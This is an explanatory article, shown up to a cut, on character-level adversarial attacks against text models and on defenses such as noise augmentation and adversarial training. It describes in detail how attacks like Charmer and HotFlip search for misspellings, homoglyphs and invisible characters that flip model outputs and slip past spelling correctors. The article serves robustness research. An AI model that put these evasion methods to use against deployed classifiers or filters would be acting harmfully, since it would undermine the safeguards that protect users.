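# Defenses for text models against typos and other character-level changes

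## How character edits mislead text models and how robustness is measured

A text model takes written language as input and returns a label (such as "spam" or "positive review"), a translation or, for a large language model, more text. A character edit inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps single characters in that input. People make such edits by accident when they type, and readers can usually still understand the text. Some people also make them on purpose. Spammers, for example, have long misspelled the words that filters look for while keeping the message legible. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) cites this practice as evidence that the problem exists outside research.

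An adversarial misspelling is an edit that someone chooses because it makes a model err. It may look exactly like a typo, but the two need different measurements because a model can handle nearly every accidental typo correctly and still fail on most sentences that someone deliberately attacks.

### Kinds of edit

Pruthi and colleagues studied four edits inside words: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and hitting a neighboring key. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of models and test questions for comparing the programs that split text into pieces, also covers misplaced spaces, look-alike characters (homoglyphs) and invisible characters that take up no width.

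| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Swap | beautiful → beuatiful |
| Drop | downbeat → dwnbeat |
| Add | movie → moviie |
| Neighboring key | movie → mobie |
| Changed spacing | the movie → them ovie |
| Look-alike character | "movie" with a Cyrillic "о" for the Latin "o" |
| Invisible character | "movie" with a zero-width space after the "o" |

A computer stores every character as a number, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters have different numbers although most fonts draw them alike. The edits in the last two rows are therefore invisible on screen, but they change the model's input just as a typo would.

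### From letters to tokens

Most current language models use a subword tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts with single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of learned values). The rest of the model works only from these vectors.

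Now take the word "young" and add a letter by mistake, an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025):

1. The correct word is one vocabulary entry, so the model receives one vector, which it learned from many sentences about young people and animals.
2. The typo "youneg" has no entry of its own.
3. The tokenizer falls back on shorter entries that do exist and returns "you" and "neg".
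4. The model receives two vectors, both learned from other contexts, and has to work out from the surrounding words that they stand for "young".

A misplaced space does similar damage. Altıntaş and colleagues report that when the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") came one letter too late, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 split the phrase into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". How badly a typo fragments a word depends on the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. A tokenizer built on web pages where "teh" is common may well have an entry for it.

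According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), Benamar and colleagues (2022) used two French language models to compare the tokens of misspelled words with those of the correct spellings. They took 100 misspelled French words from each of three collections of text. The average cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors that point the same way, was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text.

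Splitting a word into several tokens may do harm even when the word is spelled correctly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on inputs in which no word was split. In one of its examples, "Ostriches" breaks into four pieces. Words that split are also rarer, which may explain part of the gap, though in a few cases replacing the split word with a synonym helped. Some edits do harm without causing a split. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 *TokSuite* models fail, although both words have their own entries in the vocabulary.

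Older word-level models have a fixed list of whole words and replace any word outside it with one shared placeholder. A sentiment classifier of this kind loses useful information when "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful". Pruthi and colleagues found that models using word pieces are even less robust to edits chosen by an attacker, although part of the misspelled word survives. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same placeholder in a word-level model, so the attacker can do little more than remove the word's meaning. In a model that reads pieces or letters, each misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can keep trying misspellings until one works.

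### Counting edits

The usual measure of a change's size is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with "Hello". "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1, through one deletion, one replacement and one insertion respectively. "Haloo" is at distance 2 because both the "e" and the second "l" must be replaced.

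The algorithm for computing the distance compares the first characters of the two strings. If they match, it removes both and continues without adding to the distance. If they differ, it adds 1 and either replaces the character, deletes it, or inserts the missing one, whichever gives the smallest total distance. Once either string runs out, it adds the number of characters left in the other. A space counts as a character, so joining two words adds 1.

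The meaning of "one edit" varies slightly between papers. Swapping two different adjacent letters gives a Levenshtein distance of 2, but Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, count a swap as a single edit, and so do Pruthi and colleagues.

Even a small allowance produces a large number of variants. Jones and colleagues let an attacker make one edit in every word, provided that the first and last letters stay as they are, and give the count for "the movie was miserable" as 431,842,320. The figure is easy to reconstruct. For "movie" there are:

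- 101 distinct insertions (26 letters in each of 4 gaps, less 3 duplicates, since doubling a letter from the left or from the right gives the same string)
- 75 replacements (25 other letters for each of 3 inner letters)
- 3 deletions and 2 swaps
- the unchanged word

That makes 182. Counting the same way gives 78 for "the", 78 for "was" and 390 for "miserable", so the whole sentence has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 variants. For the film reviews in SST-2, a standard sentiment test set, Jones and colleagues estimate an average of about 10^97 variants per review, far too many to run a model on. If the attacker may alter at most two words, the average falls to about 5 million, which still takes a lot of computation for one review.

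### Four kinds of accuracy

Exhaustive testing is usually infeasible, so papers report several numbers under similar names. A threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker may make. In the definitions below, f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, y is the right answer, and B(x) is the set containing x and every variant of it that the threat model allows.

- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs with f(x) = y.
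- Attack accuracy is the share with f(a(x)) = y, where a(x) is the variant that one particular attack picks from B(x).
- Robust accuracy is the share for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).
- Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

These definitions put three of the numbers in a fixed order. If the model is right on every allowed variant, it is right on the one the attack picked, so robust accuracy can never exceed attack accuracy. And any input with a valid proof really is robust, while a proof method may fail on inputs that are robust all the same, so certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy:

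certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, since the unaltered text is among the variants.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. For 40 of those 90, an attack finds a misspelling that changes the label, which leaves an attack accuracy of 50%. A complete search would have found one for 15 more, so robust accuracy is 35%. A proof method can show that no such misspelling exists for 20 of the remaining 35. Together, the proof and the attack show that robust accuracy is between 20% and 50%, but the attack alone doesn't show how far below 50% it is. A low attack accuracy therefore shows that a model is fragile, while a high one may only mean that the search was poor.

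Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which for classifiers is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack flips. The conversion is

attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that BERT, a word-piece model that Google released in 2018, has a clean accuracy of 92.43% on SST-2. Their search program, Charmer, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.02% against it when limited to one edit. ASR is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify, so accuracy under attack is 0.9243 × 0.3598, or about 33%. Accuracy under attack is useful for comparing defenses because ASR alone doesn't show how much a defense lowers accuracy on clean text. At an ASR of 20%, a model with 90% clean accuracy has 72% accuracy under attack, while one with 70% clean accuracy has 56%.

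### Random and chosen edits

A test with random typos measures average accuracy over a text's variants, while robust accuracy depends on the worst variant. If a review has 300 one-edit variants and the model misclassifies 3 of them, a random typo causes an error 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 300 always succeeds.

Pruthi and colleagues showed how large the difference can be for 2019 models. Their attack tried each allowed edit in a film review until one changed the predicted sentiment. For two edits, it kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most, then tried every edit on the remaining words. This shortcut may miss some pairs. The table gives accuracy when the attacker could use all four edit types. A BiLSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a sentence in both directions.

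| Model and its input | No edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| BiLSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| BiLSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

There were only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. BERT was the best model on clean text, but after one edit it scored well below the plain word-list model. Its score fell most when the attacker could only add letters (to 46.2%) and least when the attacker could only swap neighboring letters (to 64.1%). This fits the explanation that an attack does more damage when it has more options, since any letter of the alphabet can be added in a gap, but two neighbors can be swapped in only one way.

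Human readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones, which suggests that the edits rarely changed what the reviews said. After further training that included an equal number of randomly misspelled examples, BERT scored 41.0% against one deliberately chosen edit, slightly worse than before.

For comparison, native speakers wrote the *TokSuite* edits to resemble what users type, without searching for edits that fool a model. Across the 14 models, noise such as typos, spacing errors and scanning errors reduced accuracy by an average of 15% of its original value in English and 21% in the other languages. By the same measure, BERT's fall from 90.3% to 45.8% is a 49% loss. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect such a gap between an average and a worst case.

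### Why the outer letters usually stay fixed

An attack counts only if a person still reads the text correctly. Asking people about every variant is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker edit only the inner letters of a word, and Jones and colleagues followed them. Both groups cite research on reading to justify this restriction.

A text that circulated online in September 2003 claimed, in scrambled spelling, that researchers at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge knew of no such study there. The idea goes back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis at Nottingham. Rawlinson later wrote that randomizing the middle letters had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding.

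Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) later measured how much swapped letters slow reading. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, they tracked the eye movements of thirty students reading sentences in which most of the longer words had two letters swapped. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute, but slowed to 227 when the swaps were inside words, 189 when they were at the end and 163 when they were at the beginning. Outer letters therefore do matter more, so the rule has a real basis.

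The rule is only a rough guide to legibility, though. The evidence for easy reading concerns swaps, but the rule also allows replacements, which are far harder to read. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones ("pncblem" for "problem") doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. Those examples change more than one letter, so a single replacement should slow reading less. Even swaps that keep the outer letters fixed do not guarantee legibility. Davis gives the example of "magltheuansr", which keeps both outer letters of "manslaughter". An inner swap can also produce a different word, as when "salt" becomes "slat".

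The rule also excludes edits that readers can cope with. The students in the 2006 experiment answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half of them reported not understanding a few words. An attacker who wants readers to understand a message has little reason to leave the first letter unchanged if changing it only slows them down. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that one illegible word may not matter when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

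Besides edits to a word's first or last letter, the usual limits exclude inserted and deleted spaces, look-alike and invisible characters, and a second edit to the same word. Pruthi and colleagues also exclude edits to words of fewer than four letters, whereas Jones and colleagues allow edits to three-letter words. The exclusion of spaces is notable because *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) found that extra spaces were common among the edits selected by a search for ones that mislead large language models.

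### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and chooses edits to defeat it. Suppose a spelling corrector cleans up text before it reaches a classifier. A tester could collect misspellings that fool the classifier alone, run them through the corrector and count how many it repairs. This test measures how well the defense works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive attacker instead searches for edits that fool the classifier even after correction. These might include a misspelling that the corrector turns into the wrong word, or "weak" for "week", which a corrector that checks each word separately leaves alone because it is correctly spelled.

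Such an attacker also knows the assumptions behind the defense. If the defense covers only edits to lowercase letters inside words, the attacker can edit something else. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that lifting one such restriction could raise the attack success rate against a defense from under 1% to 98%. Allowing more edits of the same kinds can also lower accuracy. With the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, BERT was 75.0% accurate on film reviews when the attacker chose one edit per review. Accuracy fell to 53.2% when Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, even though their search sampled only a tiny fraction of the variants.

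Pruthi and colleagues note that a real attacker may be able to query a system only a few times, so worst-case accuracy understates how well a model would do in practice. This objection is fair for a service that limits queries and watches for abuse. It is weaker for spam, where one misspelling that works can be reused in any number of messages, and for models that anyone can download and attack without a query limit. Certified accuracy, and robust accuracy in the rare systems where a complete check is feasible, do not depend on the attacker's skill or patience. They do still depend on the threat model, so a proof that covers only changes to inner letters does not cover an added space.

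## Training on randomly misspelled text

A model that has processed only correct spelling has had little chance to learn that "beuatiful" means "beautiful". The most direct remedy is to put misspellings into its training data, which researchers call noise augmentation. It adds no work once the model is in use. The procedure is:

1. Choose the kinds of edit, such as swaps, drops and neighboring keys.
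2. Choose a rate, meaning how many words to alter and how much of the text to leave correct.
3. Make misspelled copies of the training examples by applying the edits at random.
4. Give each copy the same label (or translation) as the original.
5. Train on the mixture.

Step 4 assumes that a typo leaves the right answer unchanged, which is usually but not always true. For example, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, give "search type" as a random typo of "search typo". The typo rate is a compromise, since a model trained on little correct text may get worse at handling it. Typos can be generated once and reused, or generated anew on every pass for more variety. The kinds of edit matter most, because training on one kind may not help with another.

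### Whether the training noise matches the real noise

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran an early test of this. They translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English and corrupted the source text in five ways:

- Swap: exchange two adjacent inner letters in each word (noise → nosie).
- Middle scramble: shuffle all the inner letters (noise → nisoe).
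- Full scramble: shuffle every letter (noise → iones).
- Keyboard: replace one letter in each word with a neighboring key (noise → noide).
- Natural errors: replace a word with an error that a person actually made, if the collection has one.

The natural errors came from Wikipedia edit histories, language learners and corrected essays. They altered 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts and included wrong accents, homophones and verb endings as well as typos.

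The model in the table below builds each word's vector from its letters, using filters that respond to short letter sequences. The scores are for French and use BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
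| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on, but little of this carried over to other kinds. Training on full scrambles also covered swaps, which are among the orders a scramble can produce. The same training reduced the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1, so noise augmentation can make a model worse at typos that were not in its training data. Training on a mixture of three kinds gave reasonable results on all three but lowered the score on clean text by about 5.6 points.

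None of the artificial noises helped much with natural errors. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk went through about 40 natural German errors by hand. About a third followed pronunciation ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and another third left out a letter ("erfaren" for "erfahren"). The four artificial noises are not designed to produce either kind, and all of them keep the word's length the same.

The good score of the model trained on natural errors should be treated with some caution, because the model had probably seen many of the exact test misspellings during training. The training and test errors came from the same list, which for German covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 errors each. The model's low score on clean text may have a similar cause. The training set replaced every word for which the list had an error, so the correct spellings of those words never appeared in it.

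Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reported more encouraging results with a different method in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of words unaltered and gave each of four edits (deletion, insertion, replacement and swap) a 10% chance, drawing new typos on every pass. They then tested on natural errors only. With errors in as many words as the error lists allowed, training on typos raised the German score from 12.5 to 23.3. This recovered half of the loss caused by the errors, compared with 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Clean scores changed by less than one point in all three languages.

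To see which kinds of edit improved the score, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on each of the four kinds alone and on the mixture of the other three. The score was 12.5 without any training noise and 23.3 with all four kinds.

| Edit | Score with this edit alone | Score with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replacement | 12.0 | 20.2 |
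| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletions mattered most, followed by insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that these edits shift the letters after them, which forces the model to rely less on exact positions. The importance of deletions also fits Belinkov and Bisk's German sample, which has many left-out letters. So artificial typos can prepare a model for real ones, as long as the two are similar in the right respects.

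Noise training seems to help mainly on text with many errors. It raised the score by only 0.2 points on German text with about 2.4% of words misspelled, and lowered it by 0.1 points on Czech text with 1.6% misspelled, though differences this small may be chance. It also had little effect on Reddit posts, where the score rose by 0.5 points in one direction of translation and fell by 0.5 in the other. Writers there often depart from standard spelling on purpose, as in "catho" for "catholique", which is several edits away from the full word.

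### Typos in search queries

This method suits search engines, whose users mistype by accident and want the right result. Zhuang and Zuccon studied two kinds of search model built on BERT. A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A re-ranker then processes the query together with each returned passage and puts the passages in a better order.

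Their training method gives each query a 50% chance of receiving one typo, which comes from one of five generators: insertion, deletion, replacement, swap or neighboring key. The score in the table is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, averaged over 6,980 test queries.

| System | Original queries | Queries with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.187 | 0.120 |
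| Retriever, standard training | 0.296 | 0.141 |
| Retriever, typo training | 0.300 | 0.219 |
| Re-ranker, standard training | 0.379 | 0.250 |
| Re-ranker, typo training | 0.374 | 0.289 |

A single typo in a query cut the retriever's score by 52%, leaving it barely ahead of keyword search. Queries are short, so one misspelled word is a large part of the input. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) later found in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* that a typo usually changes two or three tokens, while the average query has only seven. Training on typos reduced the drop to 27% without significantly changing the retriever's score on the original queries.

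The test typos came from the same five generators as the training typos, so these results show the method under favorable conditions. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) adds a dictionary of common human misspellings to the random edits, but it also uses one software library for both training and testing. In the one real example in Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 paper, the query "sydeny climate", the standard retriever did not place the relevant passage in its top 1,000 results. The typo-trained retriever ranked it 127th, which is a clear improvement, though few users would look that far down.

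Their 2022 paper adds a test set of 60 real misspelled queries and a stronger training method called Self-Teaching. The model scores passages for both the correct and the misspelled query, and training pushes the misspelled query's scores toward the correct query's. Ordinary augmentation trains the model only on which passage is right, whereas Self-Teaching also trains it on how the other passages should compare. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) reports that performance dropped substantially on misspelled queries even with these methods.

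### A language model trained only on scrambled words

The experiments so far add noise while training a model for a particular task. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, instead trained small BERT models from scratch on a version of English Wikipedia that used a fixed rule instead of random noise. The rule put the inner letters of every longer word in alphabetical order, so that "people" became "pelope". If the user's text goes through the same rule, the model receives the same input however a word's inner letters were ordered, so swapping them cannot affect its output.

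On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the model trained without letter order averaged 0.675, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. With four times as many training steps it reached 0.709, although the normal model did not get the extra steps. Sperduti and Moreo explain the small loss by how rarely words become indistinguishable. Only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct word forms in a large collection of British English share their sorted form with another. The standard BERT model chose correctly between such words from context 97% of the time.

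Sorting letters protects only against reordering, because dropping, adding or replacing a letter still changes the sorted word. Sperduti and Moreo did not test their models against an attacker.

### Random noise against chosen edits

When someone chooses the edits, noise augmentation does much worse. When Pruthi and colleagues added one randomly misspelled copy of each film review to BERT's training, clean accuracy hardly moved, from 90.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy under attack depended on the kind of edit:

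| Edits open to the attacker | One edit, before → after | Two edits, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% → 68.3% | 47.4% → 50.6% |
| Drop | 59.2% → 62.7% | 39.9% → 39.9% |
| Neighboring key | 54.3% → 57.7% | 34.9% → 32.4% |
| Add | 46.2% → 43.6% | 26.4% → 17.0% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% → 41.0% | 24.6% → 15.8% |

The gains on swaps, drops and neighboring-key typos help little against an attacker who can also add letters, because the attacker will use whichever kind of edit works best.

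Pruthi and colleagues observed that the model fitted its training data well but did not generalize to attacks on new words. This is unsurprising because the data has only 8,544 reviews but more than 16,000 different words, so one typo per review gives, on average, about half a misspelling per word. A nine-letter word like "beautiful" has 6 inner swaps and 7 inner drops, but about 200 misspellings with one added letter. The training data can therefore cover only a tiny part of the added-letter misspellings. This fits the pattern in the table but does not explain why accuracy on these misspellings fell instead of staying the same.

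Jones and colleagues used more noise, giving BERT four randomly misspelled versions of each training example. Their attacker could edit every word. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy under attack rose from 6.6% to 12.2%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. The effect varied widely by task. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.7% to 15.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 10.0% to 1.0% for judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing.

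Even these low numbers overstate how well the defense works, because the attack tried only some of the possible misspellings. It went through the text word by word and kept the five most promising versions at each step. Jones and colleagues limited it to four random misspellings for short words and to deletions for long words.

### Why more random typos help so little

Training tries to lower a model's loss L, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. With noise augmentation, the quantity it lowers for a text x with right answer y is the average over random variants x′:

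average of L(f(x′), y) over random x′ in B(x)

An attacker looks for the worst variant instead:

maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x)

Random copies may never include a variant that fools the model. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the roughly 432 million variants of "the movie was miserable" fools a classifier, so that about 43,000 of them would work for an attacker. The chance that k random copies include at least one of these is

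1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^k

For four copies this is 0.04%, and drawing four new copies on each of 100 training passes raises it only to about 4%. The attacker doesn't have to rely on luck, because a search can keep the edits that lower the model's confidence and build on them.

Training does not need to include every possible misspelling. The German translations improved on natural errors even though the training typos were random. But random typos teach the model to handle typical misspellings, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. Adversarial training therefore searches for damaging edits during training and trains the model on them.

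## Adversarial training on chosen character edits

If θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adversarial training aims to find the θ that gives the lowest value of

average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x) ]

This is called a min-max objective, because training minimizes a quantity that the search maximizes. One round of training goes as follows:

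1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each text x, search B(x) for the variant on which the current model has the highest loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on those variants.
4. Move on to the next batch and search again, since the weights have changed.

Step 3 treats the edited text like any other training example. Danskin's theorem, from optimization theory, supports this shortcut by showing that, under suitable conditions, the weight change that best lowers the worst-case loss is the one that best lowers the loss on the worst variant. In practice, the search may miss the worst variant, so training can lower the loss it measures while the true maximum stays high. Training for provable bounds avoids this problem by lowering an upper bound on the true maximum.

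### Why gradients are a poor guide to edits

For images, step 2 takes fairly little computation. Each pixel is a number, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss and repeats this a few times.

Characters are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount. In a model that reads word pieces, an edit can also change the number of vectors. Changing "young" to "youneg", for example, replaces one vector with two and shifts every later vector by one position. The gradient for the original sentence can be used to estimate the effect of changing an existing vector, but not of adding one.

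Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a way around this. They listed candidate sentences, padded the shorter ones with zero vectors to equal length, and gave the model a weighted blend of them. They then adjusted the weights by gradient steps and used the candidate with the largest weight as the attack. Because the blend doesn't correspond to a real sentence, it can be harmful even if none of the candidates is. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this method fooled BERT on 73% of the inputs BERT had classified correctly. A search that simply tried edits fooled it on 97% but took about four times as long.

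Gradients work better on a model that reads single characters, because replacing one character leaves the length of the input unchanged. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this to attack and train a character-level classifier. The input is a table of zeros and ones in which x(i, b) is 1 if the i-th character is b. Replacing a with b at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

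∂L/∂x(i, b) − ∂L/∂x(i, a)

One forward and one backward pass provide this estimate for every possible replacement. A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 90 has 100 × 89 = 8,900 possible replacements. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two characters, so the top-ranked edit may be harmless. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that HotFlip chooses several edits by keeping the most harmful sequences of edits found so far and extending them. It treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of replacements, since all the later characters move.

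Because the search was fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could run it during training. They reported that the resulting models withstood attacks better and sometimes did better on unaltered text too. The method can't be applied directly to word-piece models like BERT, whose gradients are computed for whole pieces instead of characters.

### An early test on BERT

Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT without gradients. They collected misspelled film reviews that fooled the current classifier, added a random selection of them to the training data, trained further, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. Clean accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.6%, but the defense gained little:

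| Edits open to the attacker | One edit, before → after | Two edits, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% → 69.2% | 47.4% → 52.9% |
| Drop | 59.2% → 63.6% | 39.9% → 40.5% |
| Neighboring key | 54.3% → 60.1% | 34.9% → 36.6% |
| Add | 46.2% → 50.0% | 26.4% → 22.0% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% → 47.0% | 24.6% → 20.2% |

Training on random typos had given 41.0% and 15.8% in the last row, so choosing the edits did help, but the trained model was still slightly worse than the untrained one against two edits. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization to new words, as they do for random typos. Their procedure also used any misspelling that caused an error, whereas the min-max objective uses the one with the highest loss.

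### How Charmer searches for an edit

Charmer, a search program by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses no gradients, so it works on any text model. It first puts an empty slot before the first character and after every character, so "Hello" has 11 positions (5 letters and 6 slots). Each single-character edit then changes one position. Filling a slot inserts a character, overwriting a letter replaces it, and blanking a letter deletes it.

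To choose one edit, Charmer takes these steps:

1. Write a space into each position in turn and record the model's loss. If the position already holds a space, blank it instead.
2. Keep the n positions with the highest losses.
3. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet as well as a deletion.
4. Keep the sentence with the highest loss.

The loss is the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one, so the attack succeeds once the loss reaches zero. Until then, Charmer keeps adding edits to the already edited sentence, one at a time, up to a set limit.

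A sentence of 100 characters has 201 positions. With an alphabet of 90 characters and n = 20, one edit takes

201 + 20 × 91 = 2,021 model calls

Trying every character at every position would take 201 × 91 = 18,291 calls. The example is close to typical, because sentences in the SST-2 test set average 214 positions. The difference is far greater for two edits, where Charmer needs about 4,000 calls and a complete search could need over 300 million.

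The saving relies on two guesses. The first, used in step 1, is that if a space does damage at a position, some other character will too. The second, used in building up edits one at a time, is that the best pair of edits contains the best single edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked the first guess by varying n. The success rate rose with n but gained little beyond 20, and probing with spaces found much better positions than random selection.

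Charmer, allowed up to ten edits, changed BERT's answer on every SST-2 review that BERT had classified correctly, using 1.47 edits on average. The edits were fairly specific to the model under attack. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried sentences made for one model on another, the success rate never exceeded 56%, and on news articles it never exceeded 10%. This suggests that a list of misspellings chosen before training to fool a model would be a poor substitute for searching for them during training.

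### Training BERT with Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then used Charmer to train BERT on SST-2, with one edit per sentence. Their loss was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers in 2019. It splits the objective into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β × maximum of D(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in B(x)

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. The second part uses D, which measures how far apart the model's probabilities are for the original and edited text, regardless of the correct label. If the model rates a review 90% likely to be positive and the edited version 40%, D is about 0.55, but if the edited version gets 85%, D is about 0.01. The weight β sets how much consistency counts relative to correctness.

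For comparison, they trained other copies of BERT with TextGrad, a program that replaces whole tokens. They tested all the models against character changes, using Charmer with one edit, and against word changes, using TextFooler, which substitutes words of similar meaning.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, one character edit | ASR, word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
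| Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from about 33% to 69%. This gain is much larger than the one Pruthi and colleagues got, even though the attacker could now put any character anywhere in the sentence. Several differences between the experiments could explain the larger gain. The Charmer training used the most damaging edits the attack could find, chose new ones throughout, and aimed for consistent answers as well as correct ones. It probably also used more data, since the commonly used version of SST-2 includes phrases cut from the reviews, while Pruthi and colleagues used only whole sentences.

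Clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points, raising the error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.6% to 12.8%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe this effect as minimal, but a service that rarely faces attacks might not accept it. They trained for only one pass through the data, and both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were still rising, so longer training might have reduced the drop.

Knowing about this defense helps an attacker less than knowing about a spelling corrector, because there is no separate component to bypass. The test already covered such an attacker, since Charmer searched for edits against the trained model itself. The experiment does not show how this BERT model copes with two or more edits. Charmer also defeats spelling correctors and robust encodings once the attacker ignores the limits those defenses rely on, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training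 the more promising defense.

### Protection against typos and against synonyms

Charmer training did not help against word substitution, which is unsurprising because replacing a word with a synonym leaves no misspelling to recognize. TextGrad training helped against substitution but may have made the model slightly worse at handling character edits. The rise in ASR from 64.02% to 67.34% is smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.87 points), so it could be due to chance. The loss of clean accuracy is more certain, and the two changes together lowered accuracy under one character edit from 33% to 26%.

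Changes in accuracy during training support the idea that the two goals conflict. With TextGrad training, clean accuracy and accuracy under character edits rose for roughly the first 400 steps and then fell, while accuracy under word substitution kept rising. One likely cause is that word substitutions often change a sentence's meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the TextGrad paper's finding that 56.5% of its own attacks did so. A model trained to give the same answer to sentences with different meanings has to ignore differences that matter. A single character edit changes the meaning less often, which would explain why Charmer training reduced clean accuracy less.

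### LEAF, a faster search for training CLIP

Two thousand model calls for each training sentence is a lot of computation. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, reduced it with a method called LEAF, which they applied to CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors and are trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption are close together. Other systems use the text encoder to search for images or generate them.

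Those systems expect the vectors that the original encoder produces, so a retrained encoder has to keep them nearly the same. LEAF therefore trains a copy of the encoder to give an edited caption the vector that the original encoder gave the correct caption. If f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f_θ the copy, training lowers the average of

maximum of ‖f₀(x) − f_θ(x′)‖² over all allowed x′ within k edits of x

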